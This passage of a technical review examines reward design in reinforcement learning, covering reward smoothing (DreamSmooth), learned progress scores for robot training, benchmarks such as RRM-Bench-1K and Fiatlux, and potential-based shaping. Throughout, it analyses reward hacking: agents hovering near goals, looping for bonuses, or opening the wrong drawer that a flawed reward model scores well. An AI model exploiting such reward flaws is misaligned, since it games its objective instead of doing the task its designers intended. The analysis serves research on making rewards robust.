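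In their worked example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, with step rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. An agent that goes back once from state 2 to state 1 gets no reward for the step back, but gets the 0.30 again when it returns to state 2. At γ = 0.99, the route with the loop has a discounted return of 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the direct route.

### What prevents hovering

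The agent cannot hover if the environment keeps moving it forward. It also gains nothing by hovering if the state records which rewards it has already collected and the reward model gives each reward only once.

Another safeguard is to give every episode the same length and keep rewarding the agent while it is at the goal. Brown and colleagues did this in Cliff Walking, a small grid task, with episodes of 250 steps. The agent receives 5 for each step at the goal and -1 for each ordinary step elsewhere, so each step of delay reduces its total reward by 6. But this works only if the learned reward preserves that difference. If smoothing makes the goal and the approach states worth 2 each, an agent receives 40 over 20 steps whether it reaches the goal or stays in the approach states.

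A penalty per step can also remove the incentive to hover, but *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that too large a penalty can push an agent to end the episode without doing the task. In the robot example, no constant penalty works if the agent can quit at the start and earn 0. If the penalty is below 2 points per step, hovering still adds to the agent's total. If it is above 2, even the direct route has a negative total, so quitting is better. With weaker smoothing, a constant penalty can work. For example, if the approach states earn 1.5 each and the goal earns 4, any penalty between 1.5 and 2 makes the direct route best.

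*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that rewards that are always positive encourage agents to prolong an episode, while rewards that are always negative encourage them to end it. Rewards that can take either sign can avoid both problems. But Kostrikov and colleagues found that these rewards are mostly negative early in training, because the classifier easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so agents commonly learn to end episodes early. Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the end of the episode, which other methods implicitly set to zero. This gives finishing its own learned value when experts finish and the agent keeps the episode going.

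Training can also correct hovering if new episodes keep entering the data. LEOPARD adds the agent's latest episodes in every round and requires the reward to rank the expert's demonstrations above them, so any episodes of hovering become evidence against it. This correction stops once the reward is frozen.

### DreamSmooth

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) smooths the recorded rewards directly. It applies to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a simulator of its environment and a model that predicts rewards, then uses both to plan or practise. The environment already provides a reward at each step, so there is no need to divide a single verdict across steps. However, reward models often fail to predict rare, large rewards.

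The usual squared error helps explain why. Suppose a reward of 10 arrives when a block first touches a bin, and the camera image hardly changes at that moment. A model that predicts the 10 one step late makes two errors of 10, for a total squared error of 200. A model that always predicts zero makes only one error of 10, for a total of 100. When the exact moment is hard to identify, predicting zero is therefore safer.

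DreamSmooth replaces each recorded reward with a weighted average of its neighbours:

r̃_t = Σ_i f_i · r_{t+i}, with i from −L to L and Σ_i f_i = 1

The agent learns only from the smoothed values. The set of weights f is the kernel, and Lee and colleagues tested three.

| Kernel | Weights | Main setting | Direction in which rewards spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Proportional to exp(−i²/2σ²) | σ = 3 | Earlier and later |
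| Uniform | 1/δ for each of δ steps around t | δ = 9 | Earlier and later |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | α(1−α)^\|i\| for i ≤ 0 | α = 0.3 or 0.33 | Later only |

*DreamSmooth* gives both a formula and a line of code for exponential moving average (EMA) smoothing, but the code swaps α and 1 − α. At α = 0.3, the code delivers 70% of a reward immediately, while the formula delivers 30%.

### What the proofs cover

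Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing over past rewards is a form of potential-based shaping, so it preserves the optimal policy. Their proof treats the whole history of the episode as part of the state, and it enlarges late payments to make up for discounting. One way to understand it is as a debt. Let D_t be the reward that the agent has earned before step t and not yet received, valued at step t. What the agent receives now is what it earns now, plus the old debt, minus the debt carried forward:

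r̃_t = r_t + D_t − γD_{t+1}

With the potential Φ = −D, this becomes r̃_t = r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), which is the shaping formula. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the kernel splits a reward of 10 into two parts of equal present value. The agent receives 5 now and 5/0.9 ≈ 5.56 at the next step, and the discounted sum is exactly 10.

Their other argument applies to any kernel whose weights add up to 1, including kernels that use future rewards. With the same correction for discounting, smoothing does not change an episode's discounted return, so the equal-totals argument from return decomposition applies here too.

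The ends of the episode are an exception, which the second proof doesn't handle correctly. Where the kernel reaches past the end, both the formula and the code repeat the last reward. With a uniform kernel five steps wide, 10 points on the last step become 12, and 10 points on the step before become 8. An agent with a fixed time limit could then gain by delaying its success. EMA has the opposite problem. If the episode ends at the moment of success, the rest of the smoothed reward is never delivered, and by the formula at α = 0.3 the agent receives only 3 of its 10 points. These errors matter little in long episodes with rewards in the middle, but a great deal when a single reward comes at the end.

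The code for the Gaussian and uniform kernels also omits the correction for discounting. The omission has little effect, because the gain from reward that arrives early nearly cancels the loss from reward that arrives late.

A more serious limit is that the reward model may lack the information it needs to predict the smoothed reward. Under a past-only kernel, the smoothed reward depends on events that have already happened, so a model with a memory can in principle compute it. A Gaussian kernel also gives reward before the event, when whether the event will happen still depends on what the agent does next. If 60% of episodes that pass through an approach state go on to succeed, and the smoothed reward there is 2 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, the best prediction is 1.2. That prediction changes when the policy changes, so there is no fixed reward function for the shaping proof to apply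 to. Lee and colleagues say there is "no theoretical guarantee" in this case. The argument about equal sums still applies to the recorded rewards, but not to the model's predictions in new situations.

Later work sometimes omits this distinction. *RMIO* (2024), which trains teams of agents with DreamSmooth's Gaussian kernel, states that smoothing leaves the optimal strategy unchanged. This holds for the recorded reward sums, except at the edges of an episode, but the agents learn from predicted rewards.

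New episodes can correct the predictions. In the robot example, suppose the data contain one successful episode, in which the agent passes through an approach state once and the smoothed reward there is 2. The agent then hovers in that state for ten steps and never finishes, so the smoothed reward is zero at each of those steps. The average for the state falls to 2/11, or about 0.18, and another ten steps of hovering would earn only 1.8. Lee and colleagues report that their reward models adapted as the policy changed.

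### Results in four environments

Lee and colleagues added smoothing to DreamerV3, a leading model-based method at the time, and ran each version three times.

| Environment | Task | Effect of smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboDesk | Three manipulation tasks in order, 300 points for each | Better with all kernels, especially Gaussian and uniform |
| Hand | Rotate a block to a series of orientations, 300 points for each | Better with all kernels, especially Gaussian and uniform |
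| Earthmoving | Pick up rocks with a wheel loader and dump them in a truck | Better with all kernels, especially Gaussian and uniform |
| Crafter | Survive in a Minecraft-like world, 1 point for the first time the agent reaches each of 22 achievements | Worse with Gaussian and uniform |

On RoboDesk, the original agent learned the first task and then got stuck, because its reward model didn't reliably detect when the second was completed. On Earthmoving, it often dropped rocks beside the truck. With smoothing, the reward model detected most of the large rewards.

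Lee and colleagues checked other explanations for the missed rewards. Larger reward models hardly helped. Showing the model more sequences with large rewards helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing. On two standard benchmarks where rewards are easy to predict, smoothing made little difference.

In Crafter, smoothing made the reward model better at detecting real rewards for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached, but the agents did worse. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model was making false positives, predicting a substantial reward where there was none. They tested this with one-sided uniform kernels. The kernel that used only the current and four past rewards did best, followed by the symmetric kernel, and then the kernel that used only the current and four future rewards. Reward models that had to anticipate future rewards also produced more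 false positives. Without smoothing, the model made few false positives but missed many real rewards.

This is the closest thing in these experiments to the hovering problem, since a false positive rewards the agent for an achievement it has not reached. But the experiments don't show agents hovering, and false positives could harm learning in other ways. The ranking of the kernels supports using only past rewards, as EMA does, when an environment has many small rewards that are easy to mistake for one another. On the other three tasks, the kernels that used future rewards did better than EMA despite their weaker guarantee.

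Smoothing also needs some reward to spread. Lee and colleagues' first three tasks combined large occasional rewards with smaller, frequent ones that guided the agent. In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried Gaussian smoothing with σ = 8 on simulated robot-arm tasks that gave a reward only for success, and found no significant improvement over the same method without smoothing. Their own method, which uses potential-based shaping, did better. The size of the gap may not be reliable, because they were testing a rival method and used a wider kernel than the original. But the explanation that an episode without any success has only zeros to smooth is convincing.

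### Smooth rewards and smooth predictions

Some methods apply a similar penalty to a different quantity. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) penalises squared differences between neighbouring outputs of a language model's reward model, using a formula much like LEOPARD's. But each output is a prediction of the final score, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction, as in RUDDER.

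Rewarding the robot for changes in its predicted final score removes the incentive to hover. Suppose the prediction is 8 in the last approach state. If the robot stays there for ten steps and the prediction doesn't change, it receives no reward. If a training method mistakenly used the prediction itself as the reward at every step, the robot would receive 80 over the same ten steps. So anyone who reuses such a model has to know whether it outputs the predicted score or the change in that score.

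Smoothing a prediction can still spread credit to the wrong steps, depending on how training applies the penalty. Suppose a five-step episode ends with a score of 10 or 0, each with probability one half, and step 3 reveals which. In a successful episode, the correct predictions are 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, and the jump gives step 3 all the credit. If training adjusts all the predictions together to make the differences small, with the final one fixed at 10, they become 5, 5, 6.7, 8.3, 10, which spreads the credit evenly over the last three steps. Nikulkov avoids this by treating the later prediction in each pair as a fixed target and adjusting only the earlier one. In the ideal case, each prediction is then the average of what follows, and it can still jump when something important happens.

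## Progress priors on reward

A progress prior usually assumes that later states in a successful demonstration are closer to completion than earlier ones (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*). A model scores how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1, and the training method turns that score into a reward for each step. Most of this work is in robotics. The assumption fails when a robot waits, drops something or handles the wrong object, which robots often do while learning.

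### Elapsed time as a label

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) assumes that progress at frame t of an expert's T-frame video is t/T. These labels need no human annotation, but they measure time spent. If a robot takes 80 seconds of a 100-second demonstration to line up a plug, the label just before the plug goes in is already 0.8.

A model can also match these labels by using a frame's position in the video and ignoring the picture. Three well-known methods block this shortcut in different ways.

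*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on t/T labels. The network needs some information about frame order, for example to tell pushing from pulling, but if every frame had a position code, the network could convert the code into a progress score without using the images. ReWiND therefore puts a position code on the first frame only. It also creates artificial failures by playing part of a demonstration backwards. For example, from a ten-frame video of a robot grasping a cup, it might keep frames 1 to 6, with labels 0.1 to 0.6, and then append frames 5, 4 and 3, with labels 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The result looks like a robot that grasped the cup and let go. If a video is paired with the wrong instruction, every frame gets the label 0.

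Ma and colleagues' method, GVL, needs no training. It gives an existing vision-language model 30 frames from a video and prompts it for a completion percentage for each. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did, so GVL shuffles the frames. It keeps the first frame as an anchor because a reversed video could otherwise look just as plausible. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, sets the initial scene at 0% and calls for negative percentages if the robot has made things worse.

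Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, start from human marks at the boundaries between subtasks. Each subtask gets an equal share of the progress scale, so a slow one counts no more than a quick one, and time matters only within a subtask. Their model then compares two states, "before" and "after", and predicts a *hop*:

- for progress, the gain divided by the distance still to go
- for a setback, the loss divided by the distance already covered

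Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and falling back to 0.6 is a hop of −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. The training pairs include gains, losses and pairs with almost no change, so the model cannot fit them by always rating the second state as better. Progress estimated by chaining hops always stays between 0 and 1, but the errors build up. Tan and colleagues therefore average this estimate with two others, one measured from the start and one from the goal.

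### Paying the level and paying the change

The same progress score can create very different incentives, depending on the rule that converts it to reward. Suppose a robot's score goes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 over four steps, and the episode ends on success or after 20 steps. The table compares three such rules, assuming no discounting and a score that is always right.

| Behaviour | Level at every step | Change at every step | New records only |
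| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish at step 4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reach 0.9 and stay there | 17.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reach 0.9, wait, finish at step 20 | 17.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reach 0.9, fall back to 0.3, stay there | 6.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the robot's reward at each step equals its current progress, staying at 90% earns six times as much reward as finishing promptly. Even ruining the work and then standing still earns more than twice as much as finishing promptly. The hovering problem from smoothed rewards therefore arises here even though the progress score is perfectly accurate.

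Rewarding the change in progress works the same way as rewarding the change in RUDDER's forecasts. The robot receives each gain once and loses it if the work is undone. With discounting, the plain difference in progress still gives a small reward for staying at high progress. The factor γ in the shaping formula removes this reward.

A bonus for success is a weak remedy. Without discounting, the robot can wait and collect the same bonus later. With discounting, finishing now is worth 1 + B, where B is the bonus, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9 + γ(1 + B). At γ = 0.99, finishing promptly is better only if B is above 89. Continuing to give reward after success, as Brown and colleagues did in Cliff Walking, works better. If the finished state gave 1.0 per step, finishing at step 4 would earn 18.8, more than any of the alternatives.

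Rewarding an agent at every step for its current level of progress is common. ReWiND does this and adds a success bonus. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does it without a bonus, with γ = 0.99 and episodes that end on success or after 500 steps. A robot at 0.9 progress could collect a discounted total of about 89 by waiting for 500 steps, but only 1 by finishing at the next step. *RoboLongR* acknowledges that its reward can favour long, unfinished, high-scoring episodes. Its robots still learned to finish far more often than before, but the paper doesn't report how much time they wasted.

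Tan and colleagues call the pull towards stagnation a "semantic trap". To avoid it, they add potential-based shaping to a reward of 1 for completion, using the progress score as the potential Φ. This method averaged 85.0% success on three real-robot tasks. When they removed the policy-invariant form of the reward, success fell to 41.3%, and the robot stalled in "good-enough" states. This is the most direct evidence here that the rule for converting progress into reward changes behaviour. But the method treats a task as complete once Φ reaches 0.95, so the shaping formula doesn't stop a robot that fools the progress model past that point from also collecting the completion reward.

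### Fiatlux: a reward that takes credit back

Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fiatlux*, designed a benchmark with these incentives in mind. A simulated humanoid robot has to place a ladder under a light fixture, climb it, replace the spent bulb and put the old one in a crate. For most of the distances that matter, progress is

Φ = (starting distance − current distance) / starting distance, kept between 0 and 1

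and each step pays the change in Φ. Getting the old bulb to the crate is worth up to 10 points. If the bulb starts 4 metres away and the robot brings it to 0.4 metres, the robot has earned 9. Carrying it back to 2.8 metres costs 6 of those points, and standing still earns nothing.

The robot gets each completion bonus only once, so it can't keep collecting bonuses for a bulb that is already fitted. A perfect run earns 55 points, 30 from progress and 25 from bonuses.

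Bushuyeu and colleagues also say they don't reward new records because a robot could carry the old bulb almost to the crate, drop it, and keep nearly all the credit for a disposal that never happened. The argument is right for work that moves away from the goal, as in the last row of the table above, but it doesn't quite fit their own example. A bulb that falls 0.4 metres from the crate is still 0.4 metres from the crate, so rewarding the change in distance also leaves the robot with its 9 points. The robot misses the bonuses, 5 for disposal and 10 for full success, and gets a small penalty for dropping the bulb.

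A separate ladder-climbing task rewards height only when the robot exceeds its previous maximum, so re-climbing the same rungs earns nothing. A fall incurs a large penalty and ends the episode. The task also rewards, at every step, the share of the robot's hands and feet touching the ladder. This reward has a weight of only 0.25, compared with 500 for each metre climbed and 500 for success, but it can add up to 1,500 over the 6,000 steps of a full episode. Climbing about a metre and succeeding earns about 1,000. If success ends the episode, a robot that clings to the bottom of the ladder for two minutes could earn more than one that climbs it promptly.

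We don't yet know whether the rewards work in training. The benchmark's three automatic baselines were a policy that does nothing, a random policy, and an existing robot model without further training. None was trained on these rewards, and none completed any subtasks.

### What RRM-Bench-1K measured

Rewarding an agent for changes in the progress score takes back credit for undone work only if undoing the work lowers the score. In the worst case, the score is just the fraction of the time limit that has passed, so rewarding changes in it also rewards delay. A robot that finishes at step 4 of 20 earns 0.2, while one that does nothing until step 20 earns 1.0.

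The usual test of a progress model cannot detect this fault. Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how well a model's scores for a video's frames agree with the order of the frames, with 1 being perfect agreement. They argue that a good model should give a high VOC on expert videos, where progress rises, and a low VOC on clumsy executions full of retries. Testing on expert videos is easier because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations.

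*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark built to separate progress from elapsed time. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots with five types of body attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed each part of a task and when it undid that part. A program used these marks to compute a reference progress curve for each video, and more than half of the curves fall at least once.

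Four groups of videos target particular mistakes:

- motion without effect, such as wiping a table while the stain remains
- a wrong object, destination or order
- success that the robot later undoes
- camera views that hide the decisive moment

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised ones, seven general vision-language models and one decision model. They also tested a control that ignored the video and reported only elapsed time. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any real evaluator, but it detected no setbacks and its final scores did not indicate which executions had got furthest.

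The table shows this control and six of the evaluators. The third column gives the rank agreement between final scores and actual completion, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns come from comparing the score's direction with the reference curve once per second.

| Evaluator | VOC | Ranking of final results | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
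| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 26% | 18% |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 42% | 17% |
| Robo-Dopamine 3B, one camera | 0.324 | 0.113 | 40% | 14% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 24% | 74% |

No evaluator tracked setbacks reliably. RoboReward grades executions from 1 to 5, a scale so coarse that its output didn't change on about three quarters of the transitions. The scores of most specialised evaluators, by contrast, fluctuated and often fell when nothing had gone wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol missed three out of four setbacks, though most of the ones it reported were real.

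Liang and colleagues then looked at executions where progress fell at some point or the task remained unfinished. In most of these, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf after 19.6 seconds. Five of the nine evaluators plotted for this video lowered their scores, while two ended with higher scores than before the accident.

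Among setbacks, general models detected drops much more readily than placements in the wrong spot, which look like progress unless checked against the instruction. When no camera showed the task, most models comparing pairs of images still reported progress, and none of the tested interfaces let a model report that the evidence was insufficient.

These results also show the limits of the three defences against the shortcut. Shuffling frames and comparing pairs prevent a model from using a frame's position directly, and GVL and Robo-Dopamine both caught about two fifths of the setbacks. But roughly five out of six of their alarms were false, and under a rule that rewards the change in estimated progress, each false alarm penalizes good work. The same Robo-Dopamine model did somewhat better with several camera views, catching 48% of the setbacks. ReWiND was not among the evaluators tested,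 but Liang and colleagues point out a weakness in its artificial failures, which is that a real object being dropped does not look like a grasp played in reverse.

### Teaching the score to fall

RoboLongR addresses skipped steps. A robot that closes an empty drawer produces a final image much like that of a robot that first put something inside, so the last frame is not enough to tell whether the robot skipped a step. Chen and colleagues cut demonstrations into segments, swap two neighbouring segments, and set the label to zero from the first misplaced step onwards. Their network also has a memory of earlier events. During training, if three failures in a row on the same task each reach a score above 0.65, an update pushes the scores of those episodes towards zero. This discourages stalling until time runs out, but not finishing late.

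On 180 held-out demonstrations, RoboLongR scored the correct order above a scrambled one 90% of the time, while ReWiND did so 55% of the time, close to chance. Both methods separated normal videos from rewound ones about equally well. The scrambling test favours RoboLongR, whose training included similar scrambling, so the policies provide a more independent test. On 18 long simulated tasks, average success was 31.8% with RoboLongR and 22.6% with ReWiND. Without the swapped segments, RoboLongR fell to 24.3%. On a real robot, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, against 10 for ReWiND. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that zero labels can penalize a different order that would also work, and that correcting an entire failed episode lowers the scores of the parts the robot did well.

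Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, use real accidents instead of edited videos. Nobody can say whether a robot that has dropped a cup is 20% or 35% done, but it has clearly made less progress than just before the drop. Nie and colleagues therefore keep t/T labels for clean successes and add comparisons within each flawed execution. For a drop followed by a recovery, the penalty is

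[p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m]², or zero if the bracket is negative

where p is the score during the setback and m is a required margin. With scores of 0.70 before the drop, 0.65 during it and 0.75 after the recovery, and a margin of 0.10, the bracket is 0.05. The score during the drop has to fall a little further.

Both kinds of label turned out to be necessary. Nie and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks and measured average success over the course of training:

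- time labels alone: 19.6%
- time labels plus judgments of which whole episode was better: 19.4%
- time labels plus comparisons within episodes: 36.7%

Whole-episode judgments didn't help here, probably because they don't show when things went wrong. A model that continued training on comparisons alone satisfied the most comparisons, 59%, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within an episode, too little to guide a robot. The combined model satisfied 54%, compared with 42% for time labels alone. The improved score still often misses setbacks, but policies learned considerably more from it.

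For policy training, Nie and colleagues add the discounted change in progress to the task reward and set progress to zero once the episode ends. Across 40 simulated tasks, average success rose from 44.4% with the task reward alone to 62.5%. Two other progress models, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, did no better than the task reward alone in two of the four task groups, so a dense reward is not in itself an improvement. On three real insertion tasks, 30 minutes of training produced 60.0% success with Event2Reward and 37.8% with Robometer.

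### When the score rewards the wrong drawer

A setback is at least visible, so the model has a chance of detecting it. But a robot that smoothly opens the wrong drawer never appears to go backwards, so rewarding the change in predicted progress doesn't help.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers. Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened a different drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the change in these rates, in percentage points, under four rewards.

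| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's own progress recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Actual task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The recipe row is the most directly relevant to progress scores. The recipe rewards the agent with Robometer's progress prediction, subtracts a penalty for each step, and ends the episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of executions, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures met that stopping condition, compared with only 73% of the successes.

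Training looked like it was going well from the success rate alone. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The first figure made it look accurate because most failures were attempts that got nowhere, which were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a standard result. If training maximises the score while keeping the policy close to its starting point, the best policy satisfies

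new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.7, other failures score 0.2, and β = 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25%, both at the expense of the attempts that got nowhere. A failure doesn't have to outscore success to become more common. It only has to outscore whatever it replaces.

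The effect carried over to a physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer and only to 10.0% after training on actual completion. Luo and colleagues also found a fix, which was to score each simulated execution again on images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix requires no human labels, but it requires a simulator that can redraw the scene.

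### Ranking finished episodes

Defenders of progress models can reply that many uses don't involve training against the score. A team may only want to pick the best of several attempts or discard bad recordings from a dataset. For these tasks, the final scores only need to be in roughly the right order, even if the credit for individual seconds is wrong. Ma and colleagues proposed GVL partly for such purposes, including filtering datasets and detecting success.

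RRM-Bench-1K largely supports this reply. The best evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the highest final score to the most complete execution in at least three quarters of cases, while a random choice would pick it in fewer than half. When executions were ranked by the scores of Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol, the top tenth contained about twice the overall share of full successes. Yet RoboReward was the worst specialised evaluator at detecting setbacks, so a model can be useful for filtering executions even if it is unsuitable for rewarding individual steps.

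Liang and colleagues conclude that a score has to be more faithful the harder a system optimises against it. A filter chooses among existing executions, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards whatever scores well. Filtering still depends on the choice of evaluator, and one evaluator, TOPReward, picked the most complete execution less often than chance. A filter also misses the failures that its score misses. On the drawer task, selecting by Robometer's score would keep wrong-drawer recordings almost as readily as successful ones.

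## Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

Reward shaping adds a reward to the task's own to guide the agent. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of added reward never changes which policies are best. This reward is built from a potential, which can be any score of states, such as a progress estimate, a distance to the goal or even a guess. The guarantee has conditions, mostly about how episodes end. It covers only the ranking of policies, so an agent may still learn slowly, or not at all.

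### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball could go wrong in the same way, by touching it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

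*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) presents the 1999 paper using a simplified bicycle example. It has four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Each move between positions costs 1 point, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. A plain bonus adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. The potential-based version gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. It adds the change in potential to the reward, so a move forward between positions gains 3 and a move back loses 3.

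| Behaviour | Original reward | With plain bonus | With change in potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ride straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Ten such loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the plain bonus, each loop earns a point, so the bicycle scores higher the more it loops before reaching the goal. With the potential, each loop loses 2 points, as in the original task. The potential adds 9 points to every ride from the first position to the goal, whatever the route.

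### The theorem and its proof

With discounting, the added reward for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Take an episode of T steps that starts in s₁ and ends in s_{T+1}. The discounted sum of the added rewards begins

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₂) and the next one subtracts it again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₃) and every later term, until only the two ends remain:

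γ^T Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s₁)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₁) is the same for every policy. The other term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the task goes on forever and γ^T goes to zero. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal or near-optimal.

The terms cancel in the same way from any later state onwards, so for every policy π

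V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) and Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the prime marks values under the shaped reward. The advantage is Q minus V, so the potential drops out of it. Shaping leaves the advantage of every action exactly as it was.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The 1999 paper also proves a converse, and Bahrpeyma (2026) explains its scope in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or what it rewards, only potential-based additions are sure to preserve the best policies, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

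Without discounting, a bonus that isn't a difference of potentials can add different totals on two routes between the same two states. For example, it might add 3 points on the northern route and 2 on the southern one. If the southern route is better by half a point before the bonus, the agent will now go north. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), there is always some environment where such a bonus leads the agent to a worse choice. A difference of potentials adds the same total on both routes, so it doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

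Other bonuses can also leave the best policy unchanged. For example, if the best action is always ahead by 5 points and the bonuses in an episode never total more than 1, they can't change the best policy. Skalse and colleagues characterise all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe bonuses without the potential form exist in any non-trivial environment. But a designer has to know a good deal about the environment to recognise one, while the potential form requires no such knowledge.

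### What each guarantee preserves

Return decomposition replaces the reward but keeps each episode's undiscounted sum the same. Shaping adds to the reward and can change those sums, but it preserves the ranking of policies by discounted return. Bahrpeyma therefore treats redistribution as a separate class, to which the shaping theorem doesn't apply directly.

The two reports from the opening section show the difference. In this example, decomposition gives each report's score as reward at the step where its quality becomes visible. For shaping, let Φ be the quality visible so far, set to zero at the start and end, and let γ = 0.8.

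| Report | Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Plain sum | Discounted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.12 |
| Showy | All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.10 |
| Careful | Decomposition | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.40 |
| Showy | Decomposition | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Careful | Shaping | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5.12 |
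| Showy | Shaping | 6.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.10 |

With decomposition, discounting again puts the showy report ahead. Shaping also gives the showy report most of its credit at step 1, but then subtracts 1.6 points at each of the next two steps. These deductions offset the advantage of early credit, so the discounted sum is exactly what it was when all the reward came at the end.

If γ = 1 and the potential is zero at the start and end of an episode, the shaping terms sum to zero. Shaping is then a return decomposition, because the shaped rewards still add up to the original return. RUDDER's use of changes in forecast return as rewards is an example.

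The later penalties offset the early bonus only if training uses the same γ as the shaping formula and counts rewards far enough ahead. If training counts only a step or two of rewards, the returns include the early bonus but not all of the penalties.

### How episodes end

The term γ^T Φ(s_{T+1}) is left over because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, and no step follows the last one. This term depends on where the agent stops, which the agent can influence. If the potential is high in a promising position, the agent earns a reward for quitting there. Marek Grześ pointed this out in 2017 and proposed setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, as Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. The bicycle's goal could keep its potential of 9 only because it was the only possible ending and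 γ was 1.

It's easy to miss this condition in a test. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress scores as the potential and argue that even very wrong scores leave the best policy unchanged. They checked this in a three-state environment. Two moves forward earn 1 point in total, returning to the start subtracts 0.1, and γ = 0.9, so the best policy is worth 0.9. That policy stayed the best under all four potentials they tried, including one up to 20 times as large as the real reward.

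With a potential of 1 everywhere, however, they report a shaped value of 0.71. This equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the final state kept its potential, which added 0.81. A potential of −5 in the final state would have changed the best policy. Ignoring the −Φ(s₁) term that all policies share, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 4.05 = −3.15, while moving forward and back forever would be worth about −0.47.

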